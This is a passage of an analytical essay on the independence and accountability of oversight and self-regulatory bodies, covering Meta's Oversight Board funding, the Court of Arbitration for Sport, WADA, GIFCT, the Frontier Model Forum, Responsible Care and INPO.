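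Meta preferred not to end all of the board's funding, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026). Meta and the board were discussing a compromise, under which the board might separate from Meta, work for other platforms and find its own money.

On 28 May, co-chair Carozza announced new funding through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, but gave no amount. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* cites Reuters for the $13 million figure, which is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. Tolomia adds that Meta had transferred only half of the money for 2028, while talks about the board's future continued.

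### Is the power to stop paying a form of control?

An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. The board spends that money every year, so the trustees must eventually ask Meta for more, and the trust agreement lets Meta refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". Board members and staff know this when they decide how hard to press the company. By refusing, Meta can shrink the board or let it close without threatening anyone, commenting on a case, or breaking any promise about independence.

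The board also can't easily look for another sponsor. The trust's purpose now extends to other online platforms, but no other social media company has joined, and the trustees need Meta's consent to set up a new company or move money to another trust. The board has wanted to work with AI companies, but that would require changes to its legal documents, which Meta had not moved forward with by May 2026.

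Defenders of the board can point to its conduct. It condemned Meta's new policies in April 2025 and criticised the company twice in the autumn of 2026, when the board's future after 2028 was still unsettled. Most members serve part-time and have careers elsewhere, so they can afford to lose the job. The board also won changes that Meta had first refused, most clearly over cross-check. Meta kept funding the board for years while the board overturned its decisions.

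This is good evidence that Meta does not dictate rulings, but weaker evidence that the board can restrain Meta, because the company can tolerate a lot of criticism it is free to ignore. A better test would be a binding ruling that cost Meta a large share of its revenue, but the board has no power to make one. Its orders cover particular posts and accounts, not the decisions that matter most to Meta's business, such as how it ranks posts.

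Meta's power over the board's size is much clearer. The cuts reported in 2026 came from Meta's budget decisions, which nobody on the board could veto. Even if every member votes honestly, a board with fewer staff can investigate fewer cases and check fewer of Meta's claims about what it has done.

Meta could have avoided much of this by paying for an endowment, a fund large enough to cover the board's costs from its returns. The board has received more than $280 million in total. If Meta had put that sum into an endowment at the start and the trustees had spent 4% of it annually, the board would have had about $11 million a year. That is far less than the board was used to, but Meta could not have taken it away.

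A law can also make a company pay for outside review of its decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take disputes with large platforms to certified outside bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and charges platforms a fee for each case. The platforms don't have to obey its decisions, so it lacks the Oversight Board's one firm power. But its income depends on how many complaints people bring, and Meta can't cut off that income by declining to renew a grant.

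## What did it take to make sport's court and anti-doping agency independent?

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) began with much the same weakness as Meta's Oversight Board. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created it, paid for it and could rewrite its rules, even though CAS might have to judge the IOC's decisions. The IOC gave up direct control in 1994, fifteen months after Switzerland's highest court had questioned the arrangement. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) also became more independent, but more slowly and without a court forcing it.

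### Why athletes can't refuse

Athletes have much less choice about going to CAS than companies have in ordinary commercial arbitration, where both sides agree to let a private judge settle their dispute. Under a federation's rules, appeals go to CAS, and anyone who enters the federation's competitions accepts those rules. Athletes at major events must also sign an agreement to take their legal disputes to CAS, according to Olympedia, a reference site on the Olympics. CAS published a model arbitration clause for federations in 1991, and the equestrian federation was the first to adopt it. WADA wrote CAS into its anti-doping code in 2003.

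In a 2007 case about a tennis player, the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, acknowledged that athletes have little choice but to accept arbitration. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018) quotes the tribunal's description of the alternative, which is to play "in the garden" and watch competitions on television. The tribunal still let federations impose arbitration, because specialists can settle disputes quickly and sporting careers are short. But it would not let a federation make athletes sign away the right to challenge the result in a Swiss court.

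That right is narrow. The Tribunal can annul a CAS ruling if the panel was improperly formed, got its jurisdiction wrong, went beyond or ignored the parties' claims, or denied them a fair chance to argue. It can also annul a ruling that conflicts with Swiss public policy, meaning the most basic principles of Swiss law. It doesn't review whether the arbitrators got the facts right.

### Gundel and the break with the IOC

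The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) opened in June 1984 with sixty members. The IOC, its president, the international federations and the national Olympic committees each appointed a quarter of them. CAS's *History* records only 76 cases in the court's first ten years.

Elmar Gundel, a professional rider, brought one of them after the equestrian federation disqualified, fined and suspended him over a horse-doping charge. In October 1992 CAS cut his suspension from three months to one. Gundel then asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal to annul the ruling, arguing that CAS was not independent enough to be a real court of arbitration. If he was right, a CAS ruling had no more legal weight than a sports club's internal decision.

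Gundel lost in March 1993, when the judges held that CAS was a genuine arbitral tribunal in his case because it did not depend on the equestrian federation. But they noted that the IOC paid for CAS and the IOC president appointed some of its members. According to Duane Morris' *The Development and Structure of the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2023), they thought these links could put CAS's independence in doubt if the IOC were a party to a dispute. Such a case was likely, since the IOC disqualifies athletes at the Olympics.

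In June 1994 the IOC and the associations of federations and national Olympic committees signed the Paris Agreement. It handed CAS to a new foundation, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), which took over its finances, its rules and its list of arbitrators. ICAS had twenty members:

| Seats | Who filled them |
|---|---|
| 4 | The international federations |
| 4 | The association of national Olympic committees |
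| 4 | The IOC |
| 4 | The twelve members above, with athletes' interests in mind |
| 4 | The sixteen members above, from people independent of the sports bodies |

The IOC could no longer change CAS's rules by itself. But sports organisations chose twelve of ICAS's twenty members, and those twelve held a majority in choosing the other eight. Athletes did not choose any members. ICAS also drew up the list from which both sides in a dispute had to pick their arbitrators, and in principle sports organisations proposed three-fifths of the names on it. The International Olympic Committee (1994) and its partners can each leave the agreement on two years' notice.

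### The IOC as a party

The IOC disqualified two Russian cross-country skiers, Larisa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, for doping at the 2002 Winter Olympics. CAS upheld the decisions, so the skiers appealed to the Swiss Federal Tribunal. They argued that CAS could not judge the IOC impartially and that a closed list of arbitrators gave athletes no real choice.

The Tribunal rejected both arguments in May 2003. It considered a list of about 200 names long enough for a genuine choice, and it worried that arbitrators from outside the list might behave like lawyers for whoever picked them. It held that CAS was independent enough of the IOC for CAS rulings to count as proper judgments, like those of a state court.

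CAS now had the recognition that the 1994 reform was meant to secure, so it had less reason to reform further, and later changes were modest. In 2012 ICAS dropped the fixed shares for arbitrators, and by 2017 athletes' commissions could suggest arbitrators along with the IOC and the federations. ICAS now has twenty-two seats, and the IOC still fills a quota of them.

### Claudia Pechstein's sixteen years

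In 2009 the International Skating Union banned Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater and Olympic champion, for two years because of irregularities in her blood profile. She appealed to CAS and asked for a public hearing. CAS held the hearing in private and upheld the ban.

The Swiss Federal Tribunal dismissed her challenge in 2010. The judges thought she had questioned CAS's independence too late, and that the objection would have failed anyway. They also ruled that she had no right to a public hearing, although they called it "desirable" for CAS to hold one when an athlete asked.

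Pechstein then sued the skating union for damages in Germany. In January 2015 the Munich appeal court refused to recognise the CAS ruling. It found that federations decisively influenced who became an arbitrator, and that athletes accepted this only because they could not compete otherwise. It held that the skating union had abused its monopoly by insisting on CAS under these conditions. In its *Statement from CAS on the German Court's decision* (2015), CAS correctly noted that the judges had not objected to compulsory arbitration as such. They objected to how arbitrators were selected, which ICAS had the power to change.

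Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the Munich decision in June 2016. It agreed that the skating union had a monopoly but held that Pechstein had freely accepted arbitration. That second finding is hard to reconcile with the Swiss judges' more realistic remark about playing in the garden.

Pechstein had also complained to the European Court of Human Rights. That court can only rule against states, and CAS is a private body. But when the Swiss Federal Tribunal dismissed her appeal, it gave the CAS ruling legal force in Switzerland, so Switzerland was legally responsible for it.

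In October 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that Pechstein had not freely agreed to arbitration, because refusing would have ended her career. CAS therefore had to give her the same fair-trial guarantees as a state court would. The judges contrasted her with Adrian Mutu, a footballer whom a FIFA tribunal had ordered to pay Chelsea about €17 million. Mutu could have taken his dispute to the ordinary courts, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How the European Court for Human Rights Interferes in (Sports) Arbitration*.

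Five of the seven judges nevertheless considered CAS independent. They accepted that sports organisations had real influence over the list, but were not convinced that most of the nearly 300 people on it were biased. The Swiss judge, Helen Keller, and the Cypriot judge, Georgios Serghides, dissented. They thought the way ICAS and the list were put together was enough to deny CAS the independence a fair trial requires.

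The dissenters had the better argument, particularly because athletes can't go to a different court if they distrust CAS. The majority could fairly point out that the list of arbitrators was long and that each side chose one of the three on the panel, but the president of CAS's appeals division had the final say over who chaired it. Pechstein alleged that the person who chose her panel's chair had held several posts in the Olympic movement. An athlete also can't realistically prove that most of 300 arbitrators are biased.

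Pechstein did win on one point. The Strasbourg judges unanimously held that she should have had a public hearing, and awarded her €8,000. CAS changed its rules so that, from January 2019, athletes in disciplinary cases could ask for a public hearing.

In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's 2016 decision had violated Pechstein's right of access to justice (*Constitutional complaint challenging admissibility of arbitration clause successful*, 2022). Conventus Law explains that the lower judges had given too little weight to the lack of a right to a public hearing in CAS's rules. CAS had fixed that problem by then, but the ruling revived her claim for damages. She and the skating union settled early in 2025, so no German court finally decided whether CAS was independent.

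### Semenya, Seraing and a court in Dublin

Two judgments in the summer of 2025 put less emphasis on who appoints CAS's arbitrators and more on who checks their work.

Caster Semenya, a South African runner, challenged rules that made women with high natural testosterone lower it before they could compete in middle-distance races. CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal refused to intervene in 2020. She then took her case to the European Court of Human Rights. Bastianon and Colucci (2025) point out that CAS's independence was not at issue in her case.

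In July 2025 the Grand Chamber, which gives the Strasbourg court's final rulings, found that Switzerland had denied Semenya a fair hearing. Because CAS arbitration was compulsory and the case concerned fundamental rights, the Grand Chamber said the Swiss judges should have given her case "a particularly rigorous examination". They had only considered whether the CAS ruling violated a very narrow idea of public policy. OII Europe's *Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025) reports that her complaints about privacy and discrimination failed because the court found no territorial link between her and Switzerland on those matters, so the judgment left the testosterone rules in place.

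Three weeks later the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. FIFA had punished the club for selling investors a stake in players' future transfer fees, which FIFA bans. CAS upheld the punishment, the Swiss Federal Tribunal refused to annul it, and the club sued in Belgium, arguing that FIFA's rules broke EU law.

Belgian law treated the CAS ruling as final, even though Swiss judges cannot apply EU law. The EU court held that a CAS ruling about sport as a business within the EU can't be final there until a member state's court has checked that it respects the EU's basic rules. According to Mondaq's *RFC Seraing v FIFA*, the national court doesn't have to rehear the whole case, but it must be able to award damages and grant temporary relief.

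UEFA, which governs European football, had already begun to adapt after the EU court criticised the skating union in December 2023 for sending all appeals to CAS, whose rulings only Swiss courts could review. In June 2024 UEFA allowed CAS to hear disputes about new club competitions with Dublin as the legal seat. McCann FitzGerald's *Dublin expected as the venue for CAS Sports Arbitrations after UEFA Reform* (2026) explains that UEFA extended this option to other disputes from July 2026. The High Court of Ireland can annul rulings made in Dublin and refer questions of EU law to the EU court. CAS had apparently not heard any cases there when UEFA announced the extension.

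### Why CAS changed when it did

A federation can enforce a ban without a judge by refusing to let the athlete start. CAS mainly needs national courts to keep treating its rulings as final. If they stop, a banned athlete can ask a local court for damages or for a place in next week's race. A swimmer might then be eligible in Germany and banned in France, which is the confusion CAS was set up to prevent.

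This helps explain why only some criticism from judges led to reform. In 1993 the Swiss judges only remarked on CAS's links to the IOC, but this implied that they might annul the next CAS ruling in a case involving the IOC. Sports leaders rebuilt CAS within fifteen months. In 2010 the Swiss court said public hearings were desirable but held that athletes had no right to them, and CAS kept its rule on hearings. After the Strasbourg judges found a violation in 2018, CAS changed the rule within three months.

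Other pressures may have contributed to the 1994 reform, since CAS was getting busier as federations adopted its arbitration clause. But the reform's timing and content closely fit the court rulings. It cut the link to the IOC that the judges had questioned, while leaving sports organisations as a group in charge of CAS appointments. No higher court has yet made CAS change that.

A court's threat to withhold recognition from a private body works only if the body needs something the court can refuse, a condition that also matters in arguments about AI companies. The threat must also be credible, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal has shown that it will annul a CAS ruling for bias. In December 2020 it annulled an eight-year ban on the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang because the chair of his panel had posted hostile tweets about Chinese people. A new panel reheard the case and banned him for just over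 four years. The Swiss judges have been much stricter about an individual arbitrator's prejudice than about who controls the list of arbitrators.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) does rule against sports organisations. On 30 October 2026, a unanimous panel ordered the International Ice Hockey Federation to readmit Russian teams to five world championships, because the federation had too little evidence for its fears about security (CAS, 2026). The ruling shows that CAS arbitrators don't simply obey federations, but it was not a hard test of their independence, because the federation's own disciplinary board had already found the evidence inadequate.

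### An anti-doping agency with two founders

WADA also grew out of a scandal. Police found large quantities of doping products with a team at the 1998 Tour de France, and the IOC then proposed a new agency under its own leadership. Governments objected, and the two sides agreed to share control of the agency, which opened in 1999. WADA's *General Information and Member Guidelines* (2026) says that governments and the Olympic movement each provide half of its funding.

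The arrangement stops either side from running WADA alone, but both can have reason to prefer weak enforcement. Federations lose sponsors when champions fail drug tests, and governments like to win medals. In 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for WADA, reported that Russian officials had hidden positive tests for years. WADA recommended that the IOC consider excluding Russia from that summer's Olympics in Rio, but the IOC let each sport's federation decide. WADA's president at the time, Craig Reedie, was also an IOC member.

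At the end of 2016 WADA set up a working group on its own governance. Swimming World's *WADA Foundation Board Approves Wide-Ranging Governance Reform* lists the group's members as athletes, national anti-doping agencies, sports bodies, governments and outside experts. The International Olympic Committee's *Declaration of the IOC Executive Board* called for WADA to have independent board members and a president and vice-president with no role in sport or government. It also called for both founding sides to agree on the candidates, which would have let either side block a candidate.

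WADA agreed in 2018 to have an independent president and vice-president and to add independent members to its executive committee. Its next president, Witold Bańka, had been Poland's sports minister, so a former government official could qualify as independent after giving up the post.

Further reforms in 2021 enlarged WADA's executive committee to sixteen seats. According to Infobae's *WADA approves governance reforms amid criticism from athlete groups* (2021), five seats went to sport, five to governments, five to independent members (including the president and vice-president) and one to the chair of a new athletes' council. Sport and governments, the two founding sides, still have a majority together, but neither has one alone. WADA also created a nine-member ethics board with seven independent members.

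Several athlete groups called the 2021 changes cosmetic, mainly because IOC members still sat on WADA's main decision-making bodies, according to WTOP's *WADA approves reforms athlete groups say they're not enough* (2021). The American anti-doping agency (USADA) and a group representing American athletes wanted to bar all sports officials from the executive committee. That would remove one conflict of interest, but government officials would still sit on the committee, so the conflict that the Russian scandal exposed would remain.

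Courts did not force WADA to make these reforms. CAS can overrule WADA on doping cases, and in 2020 it halved the four-year penalty WADA had imposed on Russia, but no judge threatened to disregard WADA's decisions because of who sat on its board.

Governments had more influence over WADA, since they held half its seats and paid half its budget. In 2020 the White House's drug policy office warned that the United States might withhold its dues unless WADA reformed, and more reforms followed in 2021. But the working group had started four years before the warning, and the IOC had also asked for change. The Russian scandal and pressure from WADA's founders explain the reforms better than any single threat.

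### The Chinese swimmers and the unpaid dues

In April 2024 the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD revealed that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug months before the Tokyo Olympics. China's anti-doping agency had blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen and cleared them without telling the public. WADA had accepted this explanation and had not appealed to CAS.

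WADA asked a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to review its conduct. He concluded that it had acted reasonably and had not favoured China. American officials were not satisfied, partly because WADA itself had picked him. Despite its new ethics board and independent officers, WADA still had no way to settle the matter that its critics would accept.

The US government stopped paying its dues to WADA. *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile. A Minute., 2026) puts the unpaid amount at $11.4 million, of which $3.6 million was withheld under Joe Biden in 2024 and $7.8 million under Donald Trump in the following two years. The Olympic movement only matches what governments pay, so WADA could lose twice the unpaid amount.

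WADA ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024 and has since cut research grants and travel and left jobs unfilled. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA's risk committee now considers the agency's finances its biggest risk. In November 2026, the board still approved a budget 8.5% higher than the previous year's.

At the same meeting, the board voted to limit the role of a host country's anti-doping agency in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at its own Games. This should make testing more independent, but it is not what the Americans were demanding, and it could reduce USADA's role at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. After three years of missed US payments, sports officials still sit on the executive committee. The United States has also lost influence, because a government that hasn't paid can't hold a seat on WADA's governing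 bodies.

Withholding money reduces WADA's budget but leaves its rules in force. An American sprinter still has to follow WADA's code to run at the Olympics, even if Congress disapproves of the agency. By contrast, when the Munich judges refused to recognise a CAS ruling, they let Pechstein pursue her claim in another court.

A government that wanted weaker drug testing could also withhold its dues, and WADA would lose the money just as it does when a government withholds them to demand stricter enforcement. Russia's dues are missing too, although Russia says it has tried to pay and blames banking sanctions.

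## Can an industry's own safety consortium be legitimate?

WADA's founders, sports organizations and governments, can at least check each other. In an industry safety consortium, the founders are usually all companies whose conduct worries the public. They understand the dangers better than outsiders do, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also benefit if the rules are lenient and cheap to follow. Two consortia of technology companies, one dealing with terrorist material and the other with advanced AI, have faced this problem. The chemical and nuclear industries tried self-regulation earlier, so researchers have had time to study the results.

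### One list for many platforms

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) reports that after attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators had threatened to pass laws if the companies did not act voluntarily.

GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from an image or video to identify it, like a fingerprint. When a member company finds a terrorist recruitment video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members' software calculates the hash of each new upload and looks for a match. Each company then decides under its own rules what to do with the copy.

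Companies had already used hashes against images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful in any context. A terrorist video is different because it may also be part of a news report or evidence of a war crime. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 of the videos in the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of abuses in Syria. If a company mistakenly adds the hash of such a video to the database, other platforms are likely to remove the video too. The person who posted it can appeal to each platform but may never learn which company made the mistake.

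One bad entry on an older blocklist had wide effects. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that lists child abuse images, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could not edit any page on Wikipedia.

### GIFCT after Christchurch

In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes of the footage to the database. Douek points out that nobody outside GIFCT could tell what share of the copies these hashes covered, or whether some were of legitimate news reports.

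Governments wanted GIFCT to do more, and that September the companies agreed to turn it into a separate non-profit with its own staff. Nicholas Rasmussen, who had led the US National Counterterrorism Center, became its first executive director in 2020. It also gained an advisory committee. GIFCT's *Governance* says that most of the committee's members come from civil society and that its chair may not represent a government. Six governments, the European Union and a UN counter-terrorism body have seats on it.

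The committee only gives advice, and companies hold every seat on the board that governs GIFCT. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats, and the wider membership elects up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats in 2026, and Meta chairs the board. X kept a founder's seat after it dropped the name Twitter in 2023 but no longer has one. The board also reviews the advisory committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who criticizes them.

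Human Rights Watch and other rights groups wrote to Rasmussen in July 2020. They objected to the secrecy around the database and to governments' role on the committee, because officials could use GIFCT to get speech removed without going to court. According to Douek, technology executives had worried about this before the database existed, and one predicted that governments would "all come knocking" once they heard of it.

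GIFCT then paid BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, to assess GIFCT's effects on human rights. BSR (2021) did the work between December 2020 and May 2021 and kept editorial control. GIFCT could choose which recommendations to follow.

In July 2021, the month BSR published its assessment, GIFCT announced that it would widen its database. Until then the database had mostly covered groups on a UN sanctions list, which is dominated by Islamist organisations such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT now added attackers' manifestos and other material that would capture more white supremacist violence. This made the database less one-sided but required companies to make more judgements about political writing. The assessment did not lead GIFCT to give outsiders a vote on its board.

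### The cartel objection

Douek calls arrangements like GIFCT's "content cartels", in which platforms jointly remove material or users without adequate oversight. They tend to fix what people can say across much of the internet, much as ordinary cartels fix prices. A user who dislikes one platform's rules can try another, but switching doesn't help if both use the same list to decide what to remove.

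She thinks such cooperation makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because each company can point to the group. It can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is. The Global Network Initiative, which Yahoo, Google and others set up in 2008 to protect free expression and privacy, audited its members' conduct. The audits missed how much data many of them shared with the US government, which Edward Snowden's leaks later revealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned.

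Douek does not want companies to stop cooperating. When Telegram removed some Islamic State accounts, they moved to a smaller service called Riot, and when Riot acted they moved again. Small platforms also can't afford the best tools. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that Islamic State supporters had adopted, and he couldn't moderate posts in Arabic. He might have had to block Arabic altogether, but joining GIFCT gave him a more precise way to find propaganda.

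She objects that the companies built the database first and left independent oversight for later. The 2019 reforms partly addressed this. GIFCT now has a permanent committee of critics and publishes figures on the kinds of material in the database. But these totals don't help an outsider find a wrongly listed film, and the committee can't order a company to remove it from the list.

### The Frontier Model Forum

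Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A company's trust or safety policy limits only that company, but a forum of rivals might agree on precautions that none of them would want to take alone.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes a non-profit that does no lobbying, depends on member fees and answers to a board of member representatives. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each of the six companies, four of whom work in policy or external affairs. Revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, a tiny amount compared with what its members spend on AI.

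When the Frontier Model Forum launched, its founders promised that within months it would have an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of member companies.

Research is one of the Forum's three areas of work so far, and the Forum supports it through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum now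 manages the money itself, so the companies have lost a useful buffer between themselves and the researchers who study their products.

The Forum also publishes briefs and technical reports with guidance on how to test for dangerous abilities, when a model needs stronger safeguards and how to use outside assessors. Its latest framework rates jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) by how much they help a cyberattacker and how easy they are to find and use. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026, but the Forum will decide with its members which to adopt.

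Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum share sensitive information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It did not report how often or how quickly they shared information, or whether any company had withheld any. The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies that are not members.

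| | GIFCT before the 2019 reforms | GIFCT in 2026 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Joint project of the companies | Separate non-profit with its own director | Separate non-profit with its own director |
| Board | Four founding companies | Three founding companies and up to two elected ones | Member companies |
| Formal role for outsiders | No permanent committee | Advisory committee with a civil society majority | No committee in its published governance |
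| What members share | Hashes of terrorist material | Hashes of a wider range of material | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous abilities |
| What outsiders can see | Little beyond totals | Summary figures and the committee's annual reports | Guidance and grants, but not what members share |

The Forum began with the legal form that GIFCT acquired after Christchurch, but it gives outsiders about as small a role as GIFCT did before then. That small role is easier to defend for some of the Forum's work than for the rest. Few outsiders could reasonably object if two companies privately exchange a jailbreak and fix their models. But platforms can use GIFCT's shared hashes to remove a stranger's post, which gives the stranger a stronger claim to a say.

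The Forum's guidance on dangerous capabilities is more like rule-making. In May 2025 the Forum described an "emerging industry consensus" on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need more safeguards. If the companies set that threshold too high, people who have never used their products could die in an epidemic. The guidance isn't binding, but governments and courts may treat an industry's shared practice as the normal standard of care.

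### What Responsible Care achieved

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any specific cut in pollution. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had expelled no company for falling short.

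King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked by comparing how fast members and other chemical companies were cleaning up. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file, covering 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

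Responsible Care's members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and there was no sign that they improved faster. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this second analysis had little data because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half, so Responsible Care may have helped indirectly, for example by drawing attention to companies that had not joined.

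King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection. A polluter in a respected programme looks much like a careful company, and it can cite its membership if something goes wrong. The association also had limited power to stop this, partly because antitrust law often limits how competitors can punish one another.

Later research is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to account for which kinds of company choose to join, and found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents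 prevented a year for every 100 plants.

Self-interest may explain the contrast. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have reason to follow good advice on preventing one. Much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on other people, and a company can save money by ignoring advice on reducing it. If the same holds for AI, a consortium should be better at preventing the theft of its members' models than at making members delay a profitable product that endangers others.

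The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have fixed the problem of companies assessing themselves. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents either. The certifiers checked whether companies had proper management systems, which is easier than checking whether those systems prevented pollution.

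### The regulator behind INPO

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Like Responsible Care, it was an industry's response to an accident that had frightened the public. But INPO sends teams of its own experts and staff from other utilities into each plant and rates what they find.

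The ratings are confidential, but according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, they affect a plant's insurance premiums and coverage. If managers don't fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board, and its pressure has led to leadership changes. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

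GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, made clear that INPO has no legal power over a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, does have that power. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked a federal shutdown order as well as embarrassment among its peers.

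Political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO a surprising success. The title of his book on it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the idea that one operator's accident could ruin all the others. The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care in one respect, because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO.

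Still, several differences probably helped INPO. INPO inspected plants, while Responsible Care asked companies to assess themselves and later checked their paperwork. There were far fewer nuclear utilities than chemical companies, so poor performers were easier to spot. Many utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices, so they lost little by telling one another how to run a reactor safely.

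A different danger with a strong regulator is that it may rely on the industry's inspectors instead of doing its own work. Congress had asked GAO to find out whether the NRC was doing this. When a commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, August 2010).

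INPO's hold over the industry may also be weakening. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. Older utilities learned from Three Mile Island that they would share the blame for an accident, but a new company with investors to satisfy may care more about the cost of membership.

### A plan for AI without the regulator

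Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body with more authority than the Frontier Model Forum. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that they hope to launch one by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are undecided.

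The companies took as their model FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without federal oversight, they would be copying FINRA's structure but would have no law like the one that makes brokers obey it.

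AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and a disaster at one would probably bring harsh rules for all. But these companies compete fiercely, and a precaution that delays a release by three months could give the market to a rival. A member could leave the new authority as soon as its rules began to hurt the member's business. The cartel objection is also more serious here, because three leading companies would write standards that their smaller competitors might have to meet.

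### Does the need for speed justify secrecy?

The best argument for a closed consortium is that some information is too dangerous to discuss openly. Suppose a company discovers a phrase that makes several rival models explain how to spread a virus. If it posts the phrase for public comment, it helps the people it wants to stop. Members of a small group who have already signed a confidentiality agreement can warn one another the same day. GIFCT's supporters can make a similar case, because a live broadcast of a massacre spreads within minutes. Douek notes that GIFCT got some of the credit for stopping footage of a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, from going viral.

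This is a strong argument for letting companies act before outsiders have reviewed the decision, but a weaker claim about what consortia have achieved. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its launch to get its members to sign an information-sharing agreement, and it has not published response times that could be compared with a public agency's.

A temporary need for secrecy doesn't justify permanent secrecy. GIFCT could let independent reviewers examine a sample of hashes, with the underlying videos, a month after companies added them. Reviewers could then correct mistakes without slowing the response to an attack. The argument for secrecy also doesn't cover decisions about how dangerous a model may be before its maker has to add safeguards. Companies make those decisions over months, and the Forum's request for comments on its jailbreak ratings shows that it can consult the public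 about a sensitive subject.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed making some results of biological safety tests public, sharing others only with trusted experts, and keeping the most sensitive private. An inspector who doesn't work for the companies could have access to all three groups of results and report to a government that can act on the findings. The nuclear industry accepted a similar arrangement, in which INPO's reports stayed confidential but the NRC could still send its own inspectors into plants.

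## Who can afford to take part, and does funding participation help?

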